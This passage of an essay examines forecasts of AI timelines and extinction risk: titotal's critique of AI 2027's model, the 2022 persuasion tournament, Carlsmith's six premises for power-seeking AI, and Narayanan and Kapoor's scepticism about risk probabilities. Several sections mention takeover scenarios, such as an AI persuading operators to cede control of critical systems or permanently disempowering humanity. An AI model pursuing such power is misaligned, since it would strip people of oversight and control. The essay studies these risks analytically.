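The second method, which the authors preferred, was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. They fitted a curve to the scores to estimate when AI would match the best human expert, and then added estimates for the further gaps between a benchmark and real work. titotal found that the fitted curve never entered the simulation. It gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland had instead typed in a range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic one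 from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland replied that the fit had informed their judgment, and agreed that the text should have made this clearer. (titotal had first called the omission a falsehood, but apologised after finding the forecasters' ranges in a table he had missed.)

Alexander and Kokotajlo had also been sharing a graph of AI's rising time horizon, which Alexander called AI 2027's prediction, and had presented new AI models' results as weak evidence for it. The graph's curve didn't come from the forecasting model. Lifland confirmed that he had meant it to give only a rough sense of the forecast, and he agreed that it was unrepresentative after comparing it with real runs of the simulation. This was arguably the most serious mistake, because readers who saw new results land on the curve would reasonably have taken them as support for the forecast.

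The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for their corrections. Lifland first replied that titotal's critique wasn't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, then edited the comment to say that it might be. Fixing the bug titotal found moved the median date for a superhuman coder by 9 months. All the corrections together, including Johnson's and the authors' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler method with Lifland's estimates. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

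The authors called a shift of this size normal in such a young field. They pointed out that correcting researcher Tom Davidson's earlier model, which had inspired theirs, moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. But a check of the code moved one model's median by two years, and a correction moved the other's by ten, which is reason to put a wide range around both. The remaining 30% is still a large probability for something so disruptive.

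In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance of his critique, but thought he had sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data and that the word "bad" in his title was unnecessary. *The practical value of flawed models* agreed with titotal that people should make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, but objected that he had criticised the few who were reacting too strongly to AI and not the many who weren't reacting at all.

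### How the forecast has fared

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025 and concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they described. They later put the figure at about 75%. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in March 2028, and at 75%, it would arrive near the end of 2027. These dates are rough, because much of the scenario's speed-up happens in 2027, when AI begins to do the research.

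The authors chose the measures and graded themselves, as Alexander does with his yearly lists, and like him they reported their own misses. The result also supports their claim that short timelines deserved attention, since in the spring of 2025 many people would have considered even 65% of the predicted pace absurdly fast. But the grade covers only 2025, and titotal's milder curve and the authors' accelerating one barely differ until after that year, so a good result can't show which is right.

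The authors' dates have moved several times. Lifland's median for AI that is broadly better than people was in the mid-2030s a year before publication and about 2031 when AI 2027 came out. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 by June 2025, which Lifland attributes in significant part to the model. An updated version of the model, released that month, gave medians for a superhuman coder of 2029 and 2030 for its two methods, and the authors revised their medians for an automated coder again in 2026. Their dates have moved both earlier and later, as have Metaculus's dates for general AI. GJP found that good forecasters revise often, so the revisions are to the authors' credit, but anyone who quotes one of their dates needs to say when they gave it.

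### What a forecasting record adds

A reader commenting on titotal's post said the errors hardly affected his opinion because he had never put much weight on the technical analysis. He had been persuaded by the fact that "smart people with a good track record" of predictions about AI felt that these dates were right. He considered this a completely different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation, and said he would have been disappointed if he had believed the graphs. Another commenter thought the forecast should be read as a check that the authors' general view didn't contradict known trends. Lifland said that he had tried not to adjust the numbers to fit his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent, and that the number of freely chosen values was a reason to distrust the result.

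GJP's results support giving more weight to people who have been right before, which is roughly what the reader was doing. But the first item in Kokotajlo's summary of those results for AI Impacts is past performance "in the same broad domain". Lifland's record helps most with the parts of the model that resemble ordinary forecasting questions, such as how quickly the time horizon will double over the next year. Nobody has a record of predicting how much easier each doubling becomes as tasks lengthen from weeks to years.

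Lifland is an excellent forecaster, but his attempt to estimate *d* shows the limits of careful judgment, because his intuitions gave values with very different implications. He judged how hard it would be for AI to progress between tasks of various lengths, without looking at what his answers would imply for the model. Comparing hours with weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 64 months if the first value held throughout, and after 15 months if the second did. Lifland meant that *d* falls as tasks get longer, so neither figure is his forecast. He settled on a median of 0.92 for the next model because 0.7 fitted the past badly, and he has been open about how uncertain this is.

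AI 2027's forecasters defend their model by arguing that everyone has to guess anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on when AI will be able to do legal work, even if she refuses to think about it. They argue that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is true if readers treat the model as one more opinion, but less so if the code and graphs make it look like a measurement. Formal models by eminent people have misled before. For example, the economist Paul Samuelson's textbook repeatedly projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

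Forecasting culture arguably contributed more to how AI 2027's authors handled criticism than to the date they forecast. They published their code, offered money to people who found errors, gave probabilities that others could check, and graded themselves in public. Few people who predict the future of AI make their mistakes so easy to find. titotal, who thought the model was poor, praised their openness.

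Tetlock has suggested applying short-range forecasting skill to long-range questions by finding precise questions whose answers would change one's view of the long-range question. Lifland has offered one for the disputed curve. AI now succeeds at nearly all very short tasks and fails more often as tasks get longer. If he is right that planning and self-correction will carry over from long tasks to longer ones, success should start to fall more gradually with task length before the horizon rises sharply. He told Filan that this may not be happening yet. Filan, who worked at METR when they spoke, said that AI was already close to outgrowing METR's current tasks, so a proper test will probably need longer ones.

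## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: when superforecasters disagreed with the AI-risk community

Some readers trusted AI 2027 because its authors had good forecasting records. In 2022, FRI had already questioned a much larger group of forecasters with good records, and most of them thought it very unlikely that AI would wipe out humanity this century. People who had long cited superforecasters' accuracy had to decide whether to believe them about this too.

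### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate change and 15 on long-run risks in general. They answered 59 questions, many of them for several dates. A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of the world's population died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

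Many of the experts were close to the community whose worries the tournament was examining, so they were not a neutral sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. FRI recruited experts by writing to university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It then picked the best qualified of the hundreds who volunteered.

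The tournament had four stages (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and finally showed everyone the other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at each later stage.

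FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions it could settle by 2024 or 2030, and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Neither kind of prize works for a forecast about 2100, so for distant dates FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Suppose Ada gives AI extinction by 2100 a 10% chance and guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 2% and the experts' 6%. Ben gives it a 0.5% chance and guesses medians of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 2% for the experts. The real medians are 0.38% and 3%. Ada missed by 1.62 and 3 percentage points and Ben by 0.12 and 1, so Ben gets the better score. Their own forecasts don't affect their scores. The method's designers argue that it still rewards careful thought, because if careful people tend to approach the truth, the best way to guess their answers is to work out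 the truth. In tests on the effects of COVID policies, it produced forecasts as good as those produced under ordinary scoring.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* says the argument for reciprocal scoring, which judges forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts, needs two assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the right answer, and that they have no easier way to predict each other. Both are doubtful here. A forecaster might already know how superforecasters talk about AI, for example. In the tournament, superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

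In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. FRI suggested that their estimates might deserve more weight if the scores indicate general accuracy. But people often assume that others think as they do, and when the median is low, that assumption raises the reciprocal scores of people whose own estimates are low. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, but this does not mean they were wrong about AI.

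### Two medians

The expert figures in the table below come from specialists in each subject, such as AI experts for AI and nuclear experts for nuclear risks.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters, median | Experts, median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| A natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% |

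The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups overlapped. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, which is below the typical superforecaster's estimate, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Critics cite this spread as a sign that the numbers are guesses. The AI experts' median also comes from at most 32 people, and about half of all the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

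Specialists' estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction were a little over seven times superforecasters', a gap almost as large as the one over AI. An explanation that applies only to AI, such as superforecasters not understanding the technology, therefore can't fully account for the disagreement. Specialists may see a danger more clearly than others, or people who already find a danger frightening may be more likely to study it, and the tournament's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

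The most common reason superforecasters gave for their low figure was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely hard. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and another argued that an AI fighting for control of the planet would have no more reason to hunt down remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. Others recalled earlier predictions of human-level AI that had failed, or expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Forecasters who gave higher figures replied that an AI could release an engineered pathogen, or that armed forces would hand control to AI because it was so much more efficient.

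Some of these arguments are more about the definition of extinction than the danger of AI. If an AI seized power and left a billion people alive under its control, that would not count as extinction, but most people who worry about AI would call it a disaster.

After the tournament, FRI surveyed participants again and asked them to suppose that general AI arrived by 2070. The medians below come from the people who answered that survey, so the first row differs from the tournament's figures.

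| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and a little over twice theirs in the last, so some of the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive and how quickly it would do harm. The ratios are rough because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered.

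Although the superforecasters assigned AI risk a low probability, they gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks. The experts did the same. The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks.

### Why few people changed their minds

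The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups together, but it reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that few participants had changed their minds. When FRI called some of them back in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most stood by their forecasts.

Karger and colleagues say the disagreement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do. They suggest that when nobody will ever learn who was right, people look for evidence that supports what they already think. As evidence, they point out that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. But we would expect the same pattern from people who sincerely believe the danger comes later, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

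Participants had more ordinary explanations for why the debate changed few minds. They had to argue about dozens of questions in written comment threads after months of work, and some had lost interest by the time superforecasters and experts met. One participant said that a member of his team believed extinction couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered someone estimating that fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. These are a few anecdotes from 169 people, and a few absurd answers barely affect a median. But they suggest that the debate was a poorer test of persuasion than its design implied.

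### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) split one argument for AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied them, which gave forecasters a more definite estimate to disagree with.

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which later paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review his report and make forecasts about general AI. The FTX Future Fund had started the project before the fund collapsed. The superforecasters first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform, and made their last revisions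 in May 2023. Each figure in the "so far" columns is the product of the probabilities down to that row.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | So far | Superforecasters, 2023 | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
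| 4. Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Over the first four premises combined, the two sides gave similar probabilities that AI systems seeking power would do more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, with Carlsmith at 14% and the superforecasters at 10%. They disagreed more about whether people would then regain control, which Carlsmith thought 60% likely and the superforecasters 95%.

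Much of what remains comes from the last premise, which is hardly a forecasting question and had no counterpart among GJP's questions. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Whether permanent rule by AI would do that depends on what one thinks is valuable about the future, as he pointed out when he declined to defer on this premise.

The superforecasters' own overall figure was 1%, not the 0.2% in the table. Multiplying the medians for each step can give a different answer from taking the median of each person's product. For example, three people might judge two steps, with one giving 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, which multiplies to 1%, but the three people's overall figures are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

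Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the result downwards. Someone who cautiously gives 80% to each of six premises gets 26% after multiplying them, even if she would have said 60% when asked directly. A reviewer of Carlsmith's original report, who raised this objection among others, put the overall risk above 77%. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether multiplying had moved them away from their direct estimates. The format may have influenced the earlier tournament too, since one participant recalled that roughly an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's structure and put in their own numbers.

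The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance to general AI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. But they had given 80% to the first premise, and Carlsmith wasn't sure that the different definitions justified so large a gap. "The superforecasters' estimate" of AI risk can therefore be 0.38%, 1%, 3% or 6%, depending on the event, the date and the assumptions.

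### Who deferred, and to whom

By the time of the review, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate from 5% to above 10%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), he said he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he didn't know how far to trust their bare numbers on long-range questions, and he had already known that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

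Carlsmith's last reason is a good one, within limits. Suppose he put the risk at 10% and thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters' figure would be lower. If a figure as high as his would have raised his estimate to 14%, a lower one should reduce it to 9%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average 10% (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10). So a result he expected should still change his estimate slightly. Carlsmith conceded that if high numbers would have made him more confident, low ones had to make him less so.

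Scott Alexander changed his mind more, lowering his estimate of the risk of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he wrote that the study could have been designed to make him sweat, since he usually excused disagreement with experts by saying they had bad incentives or didn't understand probability, and neither excuse applied this time. By one standard method, averaging the log odds, his new estimate is equivalent to giving the superforecasters' 0.38% a weight of 8% to 14% and his old estimate the rest. Equal weights would have brought him to about 4%.

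He held back mainly because of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was unusually worried about AI. McCluskey had met no one there with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought many superforecasters learned about AI from headlines and assumed recent progress was just more hype. He had spent months on the questions and felt he had hardly got the others to look at the evidence. Another participant, who had put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, said afterwards that the results had hardly affected his view and that his estimate would now be higher.

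*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides some support for the claim that knowledge matters. In its survey, the AI experts least familiar with AI-safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But this doesn't show that learning the ideas would have changed their minds, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn them.

Ignorance of AI also doesn't explain some of the superforecasters' answers. Most of them expected general AI by 2100, and FRI found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of AI benchmarks for 2030. On the EA Forum, one commenter argued that extinction by AI is partly a question about war, since humanity would fight back. He would trust a specialist in language models on what the next model could do, but not on whether an AI could secretly build weapons and conquer the world. This is a fair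 defence of generalists, although their forecasting records don't include anything like such a war either.

Another commenter said that AI experts' greater knowledge couldn't explain the gap, because superforecasters had beaten the CIA despite its expertise. Leech and Yagudin had disputed that claim about the CIA the year before. The commenter was using the popular version of GJP's result against the views of the community that had helped to spread it.

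A critique from outside the AI-risk community, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cited the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% and argued that governments should rely on neither. Under Carlsmith's post, a reader named David Mathers complained that the review deserved much more attention than it got, as an outside check on what most large EA organisations considered the best use of their money. Three years later a critic of FRI called the superforecasters' low figure "ludicrous" and unfit to guide decisions.

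Matt Clancy, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, did defer to the tournament's forecasts on a different subject, whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also helps people engineer viruses. He called the forecasts the "gold standard" for biological risk and put the burden of proof on anyone who rejected them. But he calculated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times the superforecasters', which led to very different conclusions. On the experts' figures, someone who values the long-run future at more than about 100 years of present welfare might not want faster science, while on the superforecasters' figures this would be true only of someone who places an enormous value on the future. Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters.

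Clancy and Carlsmith are different people, and Clancy was not speaking for his employer, so this isn't a contradiction. The pattern across the community is harder to excuse. In 2016 Alexander looked forward to quoting Tetlock at people who thought the rationalists were stupid. When Tetlock's superforecasters disagreed with the community about its most important belief, its members objected that the superforecasters' skill was untested over decades, that the question was unlike any they had been scored on, and that they didn't know the subject. All three objections are sound, but they apply just as well to the forecasters behind AI 2027.

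People who defer to forecasters can also choose which ones to defer to. One EA Forum commenter noticed that several of the forecasters Alexander had praised for repeated success, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, estimated higher risks from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. He admitted that he might have noticed this because he agreed with them. Alexander attributed Metaculus's higher figures to the site's popularity with rationalists who worry about extinction.

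It was reasonable for the AI-risk community not to adopt the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, because GJP's evidence covers forecasts only up to about a year ahead. Rejecting the estimate would have been inconsistent only for someone who would have accepted a high one from the same people, and few members of the community said beforehand how they would respond to either result.

### What the settled questions showed

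The experts had an early advantage on AI. Alexander noted in 2023 that the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while a leak put GPT-4's cost at $63 million. The experts had forecast $65 million.

FRI published a fuller comparison in September 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled (it counted each date separately). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

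| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Treated as a single question, the four outcomes were between two and four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent would raise that ratio to about 65, but this would overstate the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. All four outcomes depend on how fast the same kind of model improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that would miss on all of them.

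The experts' advantage disappeared outside AI. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general expectation that technology will move fast would have made forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This is only a possible explanation of the experts' results, because the experts in the two fields were mostly different people.

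Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Such rules do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as GJP's work would suggest, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

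FRI had also hoped to use the settled questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. But it found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100, including extinction. With 38 questions and participants who were nearly all competent, it could have missed a modest relationship. For now, short-run accuracy gives no reason to favor either the 0.38% estimate or the 3% estimate.

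More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### The expert panel

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys, about once a month, 339 people from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. Frequent surveys on nearer events give FRI quick feedback on who is right, which the tournament lacked for most of its AI questions.

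Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, defended forecasting research and its influence on companies and governments in a 2026 reply, but wrote that the early results had left him "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters predicted AI's capabilities. He wrote that most forecasters seemed to be substantially underestimating AI's progress. He noted exceptions, such as studies of how much AI helps people with particular tasks, and said the evidence was less clear on how fast people would adopt AI, how it would affect society and how dangerous it would be.

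That distinction limits what the AI-risk community can take from his admission. If superforecasters were wrong to expect slow AI progress, they should probably raise their estimates of the danger to the extent that those estimates depended on it. But Carlsmith's reviewers had been more confident than he was that powerful systems would exist by 2070, and their estimate was low because they expected people to keep or regain control. Better results on mathematics benchmarks are weak evidence of whether people will do so.

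Rosenberg also said he was surprised by how few experts in the AI industry, AI policy and other fields expected the sweeping changes that the heads of AI companies and people in AI safety talk about. FRI has had trouble comparing the two views fairly because too few of its forecasters expect such changes. It plans to recruit more who do, and to use the panel to identify the people who forecast AI best, since neither superforecaster status nor expert credentials have identified them.

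## The argument that AI-risk probabilities have unearned authority

FRI's tournament didn't settle whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of these estimates. They wrote that probabilities carry no authority by themselves. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before preparing, but they think people have stopped asking for evidence when the subject is AI.

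Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is about public policy. They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A racegoer can ignore a tipster's odds on the Kentucky Derby, but a government that limits what people may do has to justify itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that it shouldn't act on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their main example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people and companies far more than others.

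### Three ways to defend a number

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past cases, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgment.

Counting past cases works well for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. It is harder in politics. No country had left the euro by 2015, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think extinction by AI is much further from any precedent. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps anyone judge whether a superintelligent AI is possible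 or whether people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI extinction has no reference class, but add that the difference is one of degree. If so, forecasters can still make estimates, though very poor ones.

Theory lets scientists estimate the risk from asteroid impacts larger than any they have observed. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between size and frequency to large ones. They can then use data from nuclear tests, with some physics, to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computation a human-level system would need. This estimate rests on an assumption that the system needs about as much as a human brain, and a guess at how much a brain uses. Even if both were right, the estimate would not show whether people would keep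 control of the system.

Plentiful data don't guarantee a good estimate either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal, the physicist who found the errors in AI 2027's model, gives the example of terrorism, using a catalogue of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a regular pattern, and extending it to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will wipe everyone out in the next fifty years. He advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The pattern holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, but the estimate extends it by a further factor of ten million. If the line through the data curved down very slightly, the chance would be at least a thousand times smaller. He adds that even for asteroids, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect one.

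Without precedents or a theory, forecasters rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results guesses. Their main evidence comes from FRI's tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. The written arguments included scenarios in which an AI talks the operators of critical systems into giving up control, cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or leaves the Earth alone because it can find resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no quantitative model behind any of this and considered the forecasters' hunches no more credible than anyone else's.

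One result from the Forecasting Research Institute supports this argument. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons, so part of each number probably reflects how dangerous a person finds the world in general. But wide disagreement doesn't make every estimate worthless, since the same spread would appear if a few people were roughly right and the rest were wrong. Readers need a way to tell who is right, and the Good Judgment Project used track records for this.

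### How many questions it takes

Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't show whose forecasts of very rare events to trust. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The first may have the better record because she is slightly more accurate on everyday questions, yet still enormously overestimate rare dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show how hard it would be to notice that someone overestimates small probabilities. The events F and G forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F had a 95%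 chance of the better average score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit like G's.

The calculation is in a footnote. F and G give different forecasts on only 1% of questions, those with a true probability below 1%. F's expected advantage on these questions is small, and it is much smaller when averaged over all questions. Each forecaster's score also varies widely from question to question, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. They calculate that detecting the advantage despite this variation takes 1/0.01⁴ (a hundred million) questions with the log score and 1/0.01⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

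The footnote tracks only powers of ten. With the constants included, F's average advantage per question is 0.01²/4 with the log score and 0.01³/3 with the Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1. The variance of one forecaster's score is 0.25 for the log score and 0.04 for the Brier score. F and G are answering different questions, so their variances add up, and the number of questions each needs is

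1.645² × 2 × variance ÷ advantage²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. This gives about 2 billion questions with the log score and 2 trillion with the Brier score. On its own terms, then, the thought experiment is sound, and its log-score figure is too low.

This setup is unusual, though, because people normally compare forecasters on the same questions, as IARPA, Metaculus and Alexander's contest did. F and G would then give identical forecasts on 99 questions out of 100 and get identical scores on them, whatever happened, so most of the noise would cancel. With the log score, the variance of the difference between their scores falls from 0.5 to about 0.000025, a factor of 20,000.

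| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Questions needed, by Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Questions needed if F and G answer different ones | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Questions needed if F and G answer the same ones | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

The last row uses a normal approximation, which is rough here. Out of 110,000 questions, about 1,100 would have a true probability below 1%, and only five or six of those events would probably happen. Counting the rare events exactly raises the log-score figure to about 140,000.

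A more extreme exaggeration than G's can be detected with far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she would already look miscalibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to say that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of small risks.

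Much of their practical point still holds. GJP's first two years had 199 questions and FRI's tournament had 172, far fewer than 100,000, and probably few of GJP's questions were about events this rare. If 300 events are each given a 1% chance and none happens, that can show 1% was too high, but showing the same for one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events. Even a forecaster who had learned not to exaggerate the risk of plane crashes might still exaggerate the risk from AI.

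The thought experiment is also irrelevant to larger estimates. If somebody says 10% and the truth is 3%, a hundred comparable events would usually be enough to reveal the error. A 10% estimate of extinction from AI can't be checked because there are no comparable events, and no scoring rule would change that.

Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim about scoring is weaker. Because the log score gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% and almost none for overestimating a rare event, they infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But under a proper score she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range, as another of their footnotes acknowledges. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be correct should report about 0.5%. That is the probability she gives the event, so the score hasn't distorted her forecast,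 even though 0.5% looks high next to one in a million.

### Why the guesses differ so much

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. In the AI-safety community, they say, a high p(doom) signals commitment. They also suspect that forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction, because it overlaps with effective altruism. That last reason fits poorly with their own main evidence, since the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That political argument doesn't help anyone decide whether the estimates are too high.

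titotal looks for errors in both directions. One is the way surveys ask the question. In the experiment by Karger and colleagues, switching from percentages to "1 in X" lowered college graduates' median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 2% to 1 in 30 million. titotal thinks neither format is neutral. "1 in X" makes people think of lottery odds, and people seldom use percentages below 1% in everyday life, so a percentage question may pull their answers up.

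False modesty can inflate an estimate too. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks being 99% sure it won't happen would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed treated his ignorance as a reason to avoid small numbers, but most events that people know little about don't happen.

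The election forecaster Nate Silver made the opposite error in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so Trump's chance of surviving each later stage should have been above 50%. This is another way multiplying premises, as Carlsmith did, can produce a number that is too low.

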